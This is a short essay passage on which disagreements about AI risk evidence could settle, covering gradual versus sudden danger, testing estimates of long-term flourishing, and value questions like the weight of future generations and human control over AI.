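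Some evidence could also come too late to use. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, as Kapoor and Narayanan claim, people should see each new danger while it is still small. A run of small, visible incidents would support their claim, but the clearest evidence against it would be a catastrophe that nobody saw coming. People who disagree about the claim may therefore have to agree on precautions before settling who is right.

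Evidence could partly settle disputes about method. Nobody can measure whether MacAskill's estimates of flourishing are right, but people can check whether projects chosen with such estimates change the behavior of companies and governments more often than projects chosen in other ways. That comparison would take many projects and several years, and people would still have to agree on which changes were improvements.

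Evidence can't settle how much weight future generations deserve, or whether people should stay in charge even if AI would govern better, but it can show which of these disagreements affect a particular decision. Someone who thinks only living people matter and someone who cares about the next million years can both want inspectors in data centres, but they will probably never agree on how much to spend on designing laws for other star systems.
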